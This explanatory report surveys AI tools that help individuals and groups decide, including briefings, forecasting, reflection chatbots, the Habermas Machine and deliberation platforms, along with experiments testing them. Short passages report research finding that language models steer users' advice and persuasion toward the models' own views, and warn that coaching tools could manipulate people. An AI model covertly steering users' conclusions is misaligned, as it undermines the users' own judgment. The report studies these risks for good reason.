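Most decisions, such as a hospital manager's decision about whether to close a small maternity ward, have no body of clinical trials to draw on. In Forethought's design for a deep briefing, the AI system would first gather context by talking briefly with the manager about the decision and what matters most, reading any emails and documents it had access to, and doing some preliminary research.

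The AI would then analyse the decision from several perspectives. It might look at what happened after similar closures, work out who would gain or lose and how much power they have, and test each option for weak points. If an important fact was missing but easy to find, the AI would look it up. If the fact was hard to find, one option could be a trial, such as closing the ward at night for six months to see what happens.

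The manager would receive a short brief with the best options, the trade-offs between them, and a confidence level for each point. The manager could expand any point, or change an assumption, such as the expected number of births, and rerun the analysis. Rerunning it helps with judgment as well as speed, because it shows which assumptions the recommendation depends on.

Missing context is a serious weakness. Much of what matters in a decision is hard to put into words, and people may never have written it down. Everyone on the ward might know that its two most experienced midwives would retire rather than move, but if no document mentions this, the brief will probably omit it.

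Forethought observes that language models readily give standard advice for standard situations, but tend to do worse as more depends on the details. If the ward is on an island where the ferry stops in bad weather, most earlier closures are a poor guide, yet a brief based on them could look as authoritative as one for a typical ward. Forethought therefore suggests starting with decisions such as buying a used car, where people's situations are similar. It also expects people to check the analysis at first. The manager can check what the brief includes, but needs to know the ward well to notice what it leaves out.

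### Tracing claims and adding context

Claims often reach decision-makers secondhand or thirdhand. Provenance tracing, which Forethought proposes in a companion note, would let anyone see where a claim came from and how well supported it is. The system would first break a document into individual claims and label each one as fact or opinion, and as new or borrowed. It would then follow the citations back to the original data, estimating links the author did not state. Finally, it would score the reliability of each source, allowing for conflicts of interest and groups of sources that only cite one another.

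Sources give conflicting figures for how long the kidney reform in the previous section took. A tracing tool could have put those figures side by side in seconds, but it could not have settled what counts as the start of the reform, which is partly a matter of judgment. A reliability score also depends on judgments about which sources deserve trust, and users would need to be able to inspect those judgments.

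Community Notes lets users of the social network X propose notes that add context below posts that might mislead. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to push through a note that only its supporters like. But people on both sides can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a note is accurate.

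AI systems now write some of these notes, which need the same human approval as any other. AI-written notes can be ready sooner, which matters because a correction does little good after a false claim has spread. Forethought estimated in late 2025 that checking a post and drafting a note would cost between one and ten cents, which is very little for a post with thousands of readers.

Forethought also suggests having AI predict which notes readers will find helpful, so that those notes can appear before the ratings come in. Elicit's Stuhlmüller imagines automating the voting as well as the writing. Either change would save time, but it would also replace readers' approval with an estimate of what they would approve, which is a small case of reflective idealization. Forethought would keep collecting real ratings to test the predictions. This should catch mistakes, but only after some readers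 have seen the notes.

### Forecasting what would happen

People weighing a decision also need evidence about its likely consequences. Elicit gives the example of a user who asks what would happen if California tried to secede from the United States. An AI system would turn this into more precise questions, check them with the user, and estimate the probability of each outcome and of the steps leading to it. AI has an advantage here because it can consider the evidence on each of a long list of political, economic and technological factors, which a person wouldn't have time to do.

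Researchers often measure forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasting. After adjusting for difficulty, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101, where lower is better. The institute projected that AI would catch up around November 2026, with wide uncertainty. AI companies have since released much stronger models, so the results are more useful as a baseline than as a guide to who is ahead now.

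Good average scores are less reassuring for a single large decision. If the hospital manager keeps the ward open, nobody will learn whether the forecast for closing it was right. Forecasts about the distant future can't be tested before people have to act on them. The manager can look at the system's record on similar questions, but that record is less useful the more unusual the decision is.

### Errors in everyday answers

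Most people who ask AI for facts use an ordinary chatbot, with no protocol and no second reviewer. Tahmasebi and colleagues imagine someone who photographs a new, slightly irregular mole and asks a chatbot whether it looks dangerous. The chatbot answers that the mole is probably nothing to worry about, and because its last ten answers were good, the person carries on with their week. They cite 2025 research that tested two versions of ChatGPT on images of melanoma and concluded that people could not yet rely on such chatbots to identify skin cancer.

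Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the person's reasoning would be weak with any model, because ten good answers, perhaps on other subjects, are little evidence of how well the model can judge a mole.

If a chatbot gave a wrong or outdated answer to one in ten questions about how to vote, and its errors were independent, a voter who asked four questions would have about a 34% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Human reviewers make mistakes about as often when extracting data, but most are minor and a colleague may catch them. By contrast, a voter who trusts a wrong deadline could lose the chance to vote. Checking the official website takes only a few minutes, but a voter who has received a clear answer has little reason to do it. A later section discusses this overreliance.

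### Who checks the evidence

When AI produces evidence faster than people can read it, checking becomes the slow step. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) describes work shifting from doing research to directing and reviewing it, and says that complex systems' records of their own steps are too long for people to review. One person spending half a minute on each of the 146,276 citations in the Cochrane exercise would need about 30 weeks, working full-time, to read them all.

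Links to sources make it quick to check a number that the system extracted, but they don't help readers notice a study that it wrongly discarded. Gartlehner and colleagues found that missing data were the most common error, both for people working alone and for people checking an AI's work.

Spot checks are also a poor way to find missing studies. Suppose a system screened those 146,276 citations, kept 114 and wrongly discarded 11 others. A person picking discarded records at random would need to read about 35,000 of them, more than seven weeks' work, to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 11. It takes less time to ask experts for a list of studies that belong in the review and see whether the system kept them, although this is a weak test of whether it kept relevant studies that the experts don't know.

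Working faster also produces more material to check. Cruz warns that people could use these systems to mass-produce poor reviews, and wants journals to require authors to disclose their use of AI and share the underlying records. Cochrane and three partner organizations ask for human oversight, and for evidence that a tool works before reviewers use it. In the organizations' joint statement, Flemyng (2025) notes that commercial interests often drive the development of these tools, and that developers often don't validate them properly or make their limitations clear.

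A committee that gets its evidence in days instead of months could use some of the saved time to look for what is missing. It could run a second search with a different system, although two systems built on similar models may miss the same things. It could also show experts what it found and ask what they would add.

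## Helping one person think a question through

People can reason badly even when they have good evidence. Someone who dislikes police cameras can read a balanced briefing about them and then spend an hour collecting more reasons to dislike them. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think human reasoning normally works this way. Their argumentative theory of reasoning holds that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could justify themselves to others and judge other people's justifications. Someone thinking alone has no opponent to point out weak arguments, and may finish more convinced of whatever they believed at the start.

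People also overrate how well they understand things. Many would say they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people who had to explain step by step how a political policy would work became less sure they understood it and took less extreme positions. Listing reasons for their view did not have the same effect.

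But private thought is too useful to skip. The political theorist Robert Goodin argues that much of democratic deliberation happens inside people's heads, as they weigh information and imagine other points of view. In a study of citizens' juries, he and Simon Niemeyer found that members changed their attitudes more while learning and reflecting than during the formal discussions.

A reflection scaffold is meant to give someone thinking alone some of the opposition they lack. It prompts them to state their view and the main reason for it, then to say which parts they know, which they are assuming, and how someone on the other side would reason.

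### Seven minutes with a chatbot

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested such a scaffold on 1,173 people in the United States. The team, from Google DeepMind and MIT, gave each person a short neutral introduction to one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police in public places, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7.

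The team randomly assigned participants to spend the next seven minutes talking to a chatbot, writing answers to a fixed set of reflection questions, or watching an unrelated video. Participants then joined groups of three who had all done the same activity, and discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without any AI. The 391 groups were split almost equally between the three conditions.

The chatbot's instructions addressed both weaknesses of solitary thought. Once a user had given one clear reason, the chatbot was not to ask for more, because that would have encouraged them to rehearse their case. It could ask how the policy would work in practice, including the intermediate steps. It could raise one opposing consideration, but not a series of them, because users might become defensive. It had to keep each reply to two or three sentences, and it could not praise the user's view or try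 to make it less extreme. In the last two minutes, it helped the user sum up.

One participant mildly supported the Medicaid requirement, on the principle that people who want help from the government should be happy to contribute to society. When the chatbot asked how the rule would work in practice, the participant admitted having no idea and said they had been arguing in the abstract. The participant later remarked that health is the greatest source of wealth. The chatbot asked how this fit with the principle, since people may need to be healthy before they can work, and the participant found the reasoning "somewhat circular". In the group discussion, the same person said the logic seemed sound but applying it might cause several problems, and ended up neutral.

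Another participant, who also knew little about the policy, did the written exercise, listed several questions and joined the group without answers to them. Li and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate how a scaffold can help, so we can't infer from it how often one does.

### How much better the discussions were

The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates. The version they used rates each message on seven scales. Four cover whether the speaker responds to others, how well reasons support the claims, whether those reasons appeal to the common good, and whether the speaker looks for common ground. The other three measure respect for the groups affected, for other people's demands and for counterarguments. A message such as "I'm against it" scores low. In one high-scoring message, the speaker acknowledged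 the advantages of live face scanning, then argued that targeted searches with a warrant could do the same job without constant surveillance.

The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within each condition. A d of 0.31 means the averages are about a third of a standard deviation apart.

| Comparison | All groups (391) | Groups with opposing views (303) | Groups without (88) |
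|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot vs video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot vs written exercise | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Written exercise vs video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect. The average gain was 0.23 points per message, equivalent to about one message in four moving up one step on one scale. The improvement was modest but took only seven minutes. The chatbot raised scores among both weak and strong speakers. The written exercise made no detectable difference overall, though it may have helped the people who already argued best.

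Groups whose members started on opposite sides gained the most. This makes sense, because groups score points on the index for dealing with counterarguments, and practice at answering an opponent helps only if someone in the group disagrees. But the contrast is less certain than it looks in the table. Only 88 groups lacked opposing views, and the margin of error on their result is wide enough to include a gain as large as that of the other groups. Most of the 88 also discussed public broadcasting, so the topic may explain part of the difference.

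### When people changed their minds

By the end of the seven minutes, 30% of the chatbot users had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of the writers and 17% of the video watchers. Nearly 14% of the chatbot users had moved between supporting, opposing and neutral, about twice the share in either other condition. The video watchers then changed more during the discussion. By the end, the average person in each condition had moved by almost the same amount, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on the seven-point scale.

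So the chatbot led people to change their minds earlier, but not more often. Li and colleagues suggest that its users had part of the discussion in their heads before it began. If so, a scaffold might be particularly useful to someone with nobody to argue with, but the experiment didn't include people who decided alone.

The experiment also didn't measure time saved, since every condition took seven minutes. The video watchers spent theirs on something useless, whereas a busy committee could spend seven more minutes talking. Without a comparison to that extra discussion, the experiment shows that a scaffold can improve people's thinking in a fixed time, but not that it helps them decide sooner.

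After the written exercise, writers felt they understood the policy less well than video watchers did, which suggests that the exercise had weakened the illusion of explanatory depth. But they also took slightly more extreme positions, as the argumentative theory predicts. Chatbot users reported a little more empathy for their opponents than writers did, and a better grasp of their opponents' reasons. After the discussion, the difference in empathy was still statistically significant, but the difference in grasp was not. Writers still rated their understanding of the policy lower than video watchers did.

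About 42% of the writers admitted a gap in their knowledge, compared with 22% of the chatbot users, possibly because the chatbot didn't always ask about gaps. Chatbot users who admitted no gap rated their understanding about as highly as the video watchers did, so the conversation may have left some of them as overconfident as before.

The chatbot couldn't search the web, so when users asked for facts, it suggested that they look them up. Of the 53 people who received this suggestion, 22 said they followed it. Those who searched changed their ratings by an average of 0.76 points, which is more than people typically changed them while talking to their group. The sample is small, and people who search may be more willing to change their minds anyway, but the result fits what Goodin and Niemeyer found in citizens' juries.

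### Problems with the scoring

Gemma, an open model from Google, ran the chatbot and also scored the discussions, so it might have given higher scores to the style of argument it had encouraged. A second Google model scored the groups similarly to Gemma, but models from the same company may share biases. Human ratings are a more useful check. Three people rated each of 108 messages, and their combined total scores had a correlation of 0.70 with Gemma's, where 1 would be a perfect match. On respect for the groups affected, the correlation was only 0.05, perhaps because most messages received the same score. The total scores are therefore more trustworthy than those on the separate scales.

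The index also measures how well people argue, not whether they reach a good conclusion. A group could exchange courteous, well-supported reasons and still choose a bad policy. In the earlier example of the harm from delay, the value of faster deliberation depended on how many ruinous mistakes it prevented, and this experiment had no way to count them.

Everyone in a group prepared in the same way, but at a real meeting only some people would have used the tool. The result also doesn't apply to ordinary chatbots, which companies build to answer questions.

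It is also unclear whether the benefit came from the particular questions or simply from having a conversation. A trial comparing two chatbots could help separate these explanations. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes such a trial for people facing big life decisions. Both chatbots use the same model and have the same aims, but only one keeps a profile of the user's thinking, which it uses to decide when to broaden that thinking and when to deepen it. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) takes a similar approach to student essays. Neither chatbot may write any of the essay, but one analyses the student's argument and chooses critical questions to match.

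### Coaching over weeks

Many personal decisions need more than one conversation. Forethought's design for a reflection scaffold is a long-term coach that draws on a person's journals, voice notes and calendar. The coach would build a psychological map of the user, encrypted on the user's own device, and agree with the user on what kind of support they wanted. It would do most of its thinking out of view and let the user do most of the talking. If it detected a mental health crisis, it would refer the user to expert help.

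One of the coach's jobs would be to help people separate what they want from what they think they should want. The nurse from the first section, who is deciding whether to take a job in another city, might keep mentioning that the job is a promotion. The coach could ask whether she would still want it if nobody heard about it. It might also suggest an experiment, such as spending a few days in the new city, and ask her about it afterwards. AI can't speed up the visit, but a good question beforehand could help her learn more from it.

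Forethought suggests judging these tools by what users think of them after careful reflection, instead of by their immediate reactions. It also warns that similar tools could manipulate people or restrict their choices. A detailed map of someone's hopes and worries would be just as useful for either purpose.

Journaling apps are the nearest thing already on sale. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective Agency*, propose a framework for judging them, with five principles:

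- The user starts the reflection, and its meaning comes from them.
- The AI adjusts its help to the user's emotional and mental state.
- It leaves room for several interpretations.
- It shows how it reached its suggestions.
- It supports the user's growth over time, in line with their values.

Kim and colleagues used the framework to compare six apps. One app, Mindsera, automatically turns an entry into figures such as "25% stress and 75% frustration". These figures are quick to read, but the writer may stop asking what the frustration was about. The researchers also surveyed 20 users, too few to support firm conclusions. Sixteen wanted to start their reflections by themselves always or most of the time. Fifteen found it very helpful when AI expanded on an entry, for instance with further prompts, and ten found summaries and tags very helpful. Thirteen disagreed that an entry would still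 reflect their own thoughts if AI had rephrased it.

A scaffold probably comes closest to supplying a conclusion when it summarizes. A tired user can accept a tidy summary of their beliefs without checking that it is accurate. The chatbot in the Google DeepMind and MIT experiment moved towards a summary in its last two minutes. It would be safer for the user to write the summary and the AI to point out anything that seems missing.

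### Understanding a disagreement without settling it

People sometimes disagree because their values conflict, and no amount of reflection will lead them to agree. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, describe CONSIDER, a University of Oxford prototype for subjects such as abortion, immigration and war. They object to tools that count any move towards the middle as success. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to a machine that sounds authoritative.

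CONSIDER aims instead to help people understand their own values and how those values differ from someone else's. It draws on John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* that an opposing view may be true or contain part of the truth, and that having to answer even a completely wrong view helps people understand their own better. People can gain these benefits without reaching agreement.

The tool works in five stages:

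1. The user picks a subject and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified.
2. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects.
3. A second agent reads the summary and writes a profile of a realistic opponent, including the values this person would refuse to give up.
4. A third agent argues from that profile, asks the user questions, and tries to find out exactly where the two sides part.
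5. Other models analyse the conversation, including where the two sides agreed, which moral values came up, and how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

The profile comes before the argument because a chatbot that makes up its opponent as it goes along may drift towards the user's wording or reverse whatever the user says. The fourth stage could also save time outside the tool. If two people learn that they disagree about whether a policy reduces crime, they can look for evidence. If they disagree about whether safety matters more than privacy, they can stop exchanging statistics. The fifth stage is more doubtful, because users who know that a system is assessing their humility may learn to sound humble.

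CONSIDER still needs a trial of its effects on users. Sixteen experts who tried it in February 2026 identified several risks in discussion. Users might treat the conversation as a contest, become more entrenched, or come to prefer arguing with AI to the harder work of talking to people. Over time, they might adopt the system's way of describing their values in place of their own. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues think this last risk is greatest at the second stage, where the AI writes the summary. The opponents might also represent only a narrow range of moral views, so a user who had answered all of them could feel ready for objections they had never heard.

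### A thinking environment that the person directs

All these tools determine at least part of what the user thinks about next. Lukas Gloor has proposed an arrangement that leaves much more of this to the user. He first described it in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last post in a series defending moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral truths independent of what anyone thinks.

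In what Gloor calls "My favorite thinking environment", a person lives somewhere comfortable, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent advisor that knows many schools of philosophy and tries not to favour any values. The person can talk to simulations of historical figures or run experiments on copies of themselves. One copy might read the philosopher Derek Parfit before discovering a particular blog and another might read him afterwards, to test whether the order affects the values each copy ends up with. The copies can write up what they learned. The person decides what to ask, which experiments to run and when to stop, and finally gives the advisor a precise statement of their values.

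Gloor uses this thought experiment to define a person's idealized values, meaning what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition serves a similar purpose, but it has an AI work out where the person's reflection would lead. In Gloor's version, the person reflects for themselves, though they may let one of their copies make the final choice.

It is hard to know when someone should stop reflecting. Gloor thinks people partly create their values by committing to them, and that the same person might reach different conclusions if they reflected twice. Someone who stays open to every argument may never finish. If so, there is no correct moment to stop, because there is no fixed set of true values to finish discovering. An advisor that chose the moment would influence the answer, and so would a much simpler chatbot that told the nurse she sounded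 ready to decide.

In Gloor's environment the outside world is paused, so people can reflect without losing anything to delay. Gloor sees a drawback in the pause, because people who no longer face urgent problems may not form the same commitments. In the real world, people have to weigh a clearer view of their values against what they lose by waiting for it.

### Whether the questions already steer the answer

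A scaffold can influence the outcome even if it never states an opinion. If it asks the nurse about her mother first, she may judge the salary by whether it makes up for the distance. If it asks about the salary first, she may see the distance as a drawback she can accept. Gloor accepts that the order of arguments can change what a person concludes, and that even an advisor designed to be neutral has to choose some wording for its advice.

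*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models' own views influence the advice they give, most strongly on moral questions and least on policy, where their answers largely follow the user's stated view. In the voice conversations studied in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), models were most persuasive when instructed to defend a position close to their own. This could be a problem for CONSIDER, because some users might face a much more convincing opponent than others, depending on which side the model favours. A later section covers AI persuasion in more detail.

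The Google DeepMind and MIT experiment offers some reassurance, because the chatbot's users changed their views in the same direction as everyone else, and by about as much. But the final measurement came after a group discussion, which might have evened out any earlier influence from the chatbot. The experiment also covered three policies, and *Advising or Convincing?* found the weakest influence on policy questions. A scaffold for moral questions might steer people more, and those are often the questions people most want to answer for themselves.

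The Medicaid conversation shows how much a question can affect someone's thinking. The participant brought up the importance of health, and the chatbot's question set it against the participant's principle. The law partly resolves this conflict by exempting people with certified disabilities or medical frailty. Every participant had read about the exemption in the introduction, but neither the participant nor the chatbot mentions it in the published extracts. The participant later told the group that the policy might unfairly hurt people who were too ill to work.

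A question that sounds fair to both sides can still favour one. "How would this work in practice?" is harder to answer for people who want a new policy than for those content with the current one. A scaffold that always asks it may make users a little more cautious about change in general.

No way of thinking is free of such influences. The written exercise also put its questions in a fixed order, and a friend's questions reflect the friend's opinions. The objection still matters, because one popular chatbot could lead millions of people in the same direction, while their friends would lead them in different ones.

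Designers can make steering easier to notice. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), 62 people facing a major life decision wrote down everything they could think of before an AI agent joined in. Users then have a record of their own thoughts to compare with what came later. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), by Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud, recommends letting people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list, so that the wording of the question affects them less. This helps with the opening question but not with the follow-ups. Li and colleagues want developers to publish their chatbots' instructions and outsiders to audit them.

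Users can also test a conclusion by having a second conversation. The nurse could do this on another evening, with a different system and the questions in a different order. If she reaches a different conclusion, she will know that the first one depended partly on how the conversation went. If she reaches the same one, she can be somewhat more confident in it, although the two systems may have the same biases.

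## Helping groups settle disagreements

People who have thought a question through may still have to decide it with others who disagree. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* reports an experiment in which private reflection with a chatbot improved the discussion that followed, but someone still has to turn a discussion into terms the group can accept. Human mediators often do this by caucus, talking to each person privately and then proposing something everyone might support. This is slow for a large group because a mediator can hold only one private conversation at a time.

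An AI mediator can read everyone's views at once. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. A group took one question at a time, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and went through these steps:

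1. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model drafted many candidate statements for the group (32, for example), combining the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model, called the reward model, used each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings by a voting rule called the Schulze method, and used the result to select statements to show the group.
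5. The members ranked those statements themselves, and the same rule picked a winner.
6. Each member wrote a private critique of the winner. The system then drafted and selected revised statements in the same way as before.
7. The members ranked the revisions, then chose between the best revision and the original winner.

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time. A statement that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote wins. Sometimes no statement would, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest win. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes that the method is also clone-proof, meaning that near-identical drafts don't split the vote. This is useful when a model has written 32 drafts, many of them alike.

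### What the members' own vote protects

Suppose five people discuss the voting age and the system has drafted three statements. Statement A would lower the age to 16 for all elections, B would lower it for local elections first, and C would keep it at 18.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | A | B | C |
| Two people | C | B | A |
| One person | B | A | C |

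B beats A by 3 to 2, because the fifth person and C's two supporters prefer B. B also beats C by 3 to 2, because the fifth person and A's two supporters prefer B. So B wins, even though only one person puts it first and it would have come last in a vote that counted only first choices.

Now suppose the reward model wrongly predicts that the fifth person ranks A first, B second and C third. A now beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so the system selects A. The model predicted the other four rankings perfectly, but this one small mistake is enough to change the result.

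The members' own rankings restore B as the winner if the group sees both A and B, but nobody can vote for B if the group sees only A. Members could still object to A in their critiques, and the system might then draft something like B, but someone would have to think of it. The vote therefore protects the group well against mistakes about which displayed statement its members prefer, but much less well against mistakes about which statements to display.

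In their January 2026 assessment of the system, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that language models may make more of these mistakes when predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. As one remedy, they suggest letting members see and correct the predicted rankings. In the example, the fifth person could move B above A.

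The members' vote offers less protection against tactical voting. A's two supporters could pretend to like B least, ranking A first, C second and B third. C would then beat B by 4 to 1, while A would still beat C and B would still beat A, both by 3 to 2. Each option would beat one rival and lose to the other, and the Schulze method would produce a tie between A and C. A's supporters would gain a chance of getting their favourite but risk getting C, which they like least. The 2026 assessment acknowledges that the system assumes people are sincere. Volunteers in an experiment have little reason to vote insincerely, but parties fighting over a budget might have more.

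### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, the team recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The team trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This lead is modest, and the mediators were amateurs, so the experiment doesn't show how the machine would compare with professionals. The machine's statements were also longer (about 126 words, compared with 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the team controlled for length.

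Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. They saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarized the opinions, or in whether they included the minority's view.

The critiques helped. In the three main experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour a revision merely because they had worked on it, so the team ran another experiment in which one version of the system was not given the critiques. Groups preferred the statements written using the critiques.

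People's own positions also moved closer together. The share of groups whose members were all on the same side of the question rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one experiment, with similar changes in the other two. People who only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, didn't converge. But groups seemed to converge about as much in rounds where they had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from caucus mediation in general, not specifically from AI.

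The system aimed for broad approval but still gave weight to minority views. On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority view, and the first statements gave that view a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to about 0.36. Even so, opinion moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The team also held an online citizens' assembly in 2023, in which 200 people chosen to represent the UK population met for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a false belief that most members shared could have ended up in the group's statement.

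The system used Chinchilla, a language model that is now very old. Newer models would probably draft better statements, but they would not necessarily predict votes better. The 2026 assessment attributes most of the groups' approval to the simulated election. It also reports that Chinchilla, after training on people's actual rankings, predicted them better than a much larger model without that training.

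### How much time a mediator saves

The Habermas Machine drafts a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. But a full round on one question still takes about 15 minutes, because the members have to write, read and rank. If a human mediator needed four minutes for each of the two drafts, the round would take about 23 minutes, so the machine would save about a third of the time.

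An AI mediator saves more time as the group grows. A thousand opinions of 65 words each come to 65,000 words, which would take a human mediator more than four hours just to read. But as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, AI mediation speeds up the mediator's work, while participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

*Habermolt* is about delegating deliberation to AI representatives. This would remove most of this remaining work, along with most of the human deliberation, and leave something close to reflective idealization.

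The representatives might also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares human groups working on a logic puzzle with groups of language models that replayed their discussions. The models reached unanimity more readily than the people did. Because the puzzle has a known answer, researchers can tell whether a group agreed on the right one. Most political questions have no such answer, so a false consensus among representatives would be much harder to spot.

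In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) want AI to make information easier to reach, but not to speed up the work of understanding other people and revising one's beliefs. They argue that this work "cannot be compressed" without losing the changes of mind that make deliberation valuable. The 2024 experiments are some evidence against the strictest version of this claim, since opinions shifted during 15-minute rounds. But participants gave their final positions immediately after the session, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted.

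### Participation, equality and deliberation

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard for a democracy to achieve three goals at once: participation by as many people as possible, an equal say for everyone, and careful thought. This is known as Fishkin's trilemma. A national vote offers the first two, but most voters don't deliberate. An open online forum lets anyone join and argue, but the people with the most time and confidence dominate. A citizens' assembly gives a small, representative group an equal chance to think and speak, but leaves everyone else out.

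AI mediation could make careful discussion practical for far more people. But a single statement meant to please a thousand people may be short and bland, and they couldn't easily check that it reflects what they wrote. Tessler and colleagues therefore suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. Once each table had a statement, the system would look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and then among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every layer.

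Deliberating in layers can distort the outcome, however. Suppose a bare majority of six out of ten decided at each layer. A proposal would need six clusters, with six tables in each and six people at each table, so 216 of the 1,000 residents could carry it. Seating people at random makes this extreme case very unlikely. A more realistic danger is that a 20% minority, with about two people at each table, could be left out of every statement at the first layer. To prevent this, the tables would have to pass on their disagreements as well as their agreements.

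Equality also depends on who takes part. Software can weight every participant's ranking equally, but this doesn't help people who can't take part because they lack a quiet room, a reliable connection or a free evening.

### Mapping opinions and finding the crux

A group doesn't always need a single statement. On Polis, an online platform for consultations that can include thousands of people, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them.

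However, Polis works from votes and makes little use of people's reasons. Residents might all support "make this street safer" when half mean slower cars and the other half mean more police. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* adds that such methods have worked in practice but lack formal guarantees about what they will find.

A crux finder is a tool for identifying the assumption on which a disagreement depends. *Hackathon categories*, a list of project ideas for people building AI for epistemics, describes one for two people who keep talking past each other. For example, if two neighbours disagreed about closing their street to cars, the AI would interview each of them alone, summarize where their views differ, generate possible explanations, and discard the implausible ones. It would then show both neighbours the summary, ask how far they agreed with it, and repeat the process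 with their answers.

The neighbours might discover that they both care most about the local shops, and that one of them believes most customers arrive by car. They could then spend a week counting how many customers do, instead of arguing about traffic in general.

The proposal doesn't specify how many rounds of interviews the AI would need. It suggests testing the idea cheaply by having AI systems play both sides, but if language models agree more readily than people do, this would overstate how well the tool works. Public disputes are harder still, because people sometimes give a convenient argument and hide their real reason, in which case a crux finder would search for the source of a belief they don't hold.

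### Running a live discussion without a moderator

The Habermas Machine keeps its users apart, which lets them be frank without worrying about what the others will think but gives them little chance to build trust. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform instead lets people talk by video and automates the moderator's routine work.

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes an online platform where groups of 8 to 15 people follow a timed agenda and the software manages speaking turns. It privately prompts people who have been quiet, sometimes suggesting an argument the group has hardly discussed. The platform was designed for Fishkin's Deliberative Polling, in which a representative sample reads balanced briefing materials, talks in small groups and questions experts. Organizers survey participants before and after the process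 but never ask them to reach agreement.

More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025, and 54 of its deliberations had at least 100 participants. Fishkin's centre had organized just over 50 in-person deliberations in the previous 27 years. The platform mainly saves time for organizers, who no longer have to arrange travel, hotels and a moderator for every group. Participants still have to talk for as long as before.

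A trial in Finland randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or by ordinary video call, or to meet on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Results were mostly the same in a trial in Nepal, where the technology was less reliable. This suggests that software can replace a neutral moderator without changing the outcome much, at least when the moderator's job is to share out speaking time rather than broker a deal. Gelauff and colleagues have not been able to reproduce the friendships that people form over coffee and shared meals.

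### Practising before the real discussion

Groups might also settle disagreements faster if their members had more practice. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) built a practice tool from interviews with 90 people in the United States about the minimum wage and whether companies should hire local workers first. The user drafts a policy, and a language model predicts how much each interviewee would support it. The user can click on any interviewee to hear a recording, about a minute long, in which that person explains the experiences behind their view. The user can then revise the draft and see how the predicted support changes.

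In a trial with 44 university students, half could see only how support was distributed, while the others could also find out why. The second group reported more perspective-taking and acknowledged a wider range of views in their policies. The trial was small and didn't test whether the students later did better in a real disagreement.

The predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82% of the time. However, the researchers checked this only on the two original proposals, while users work on revisions that no interviewee has seen. A user could learn to get favorable predictions from the model without learning to persuade the people it represents. The recordings reduce this risk somewhat, because users also hear what real people said.

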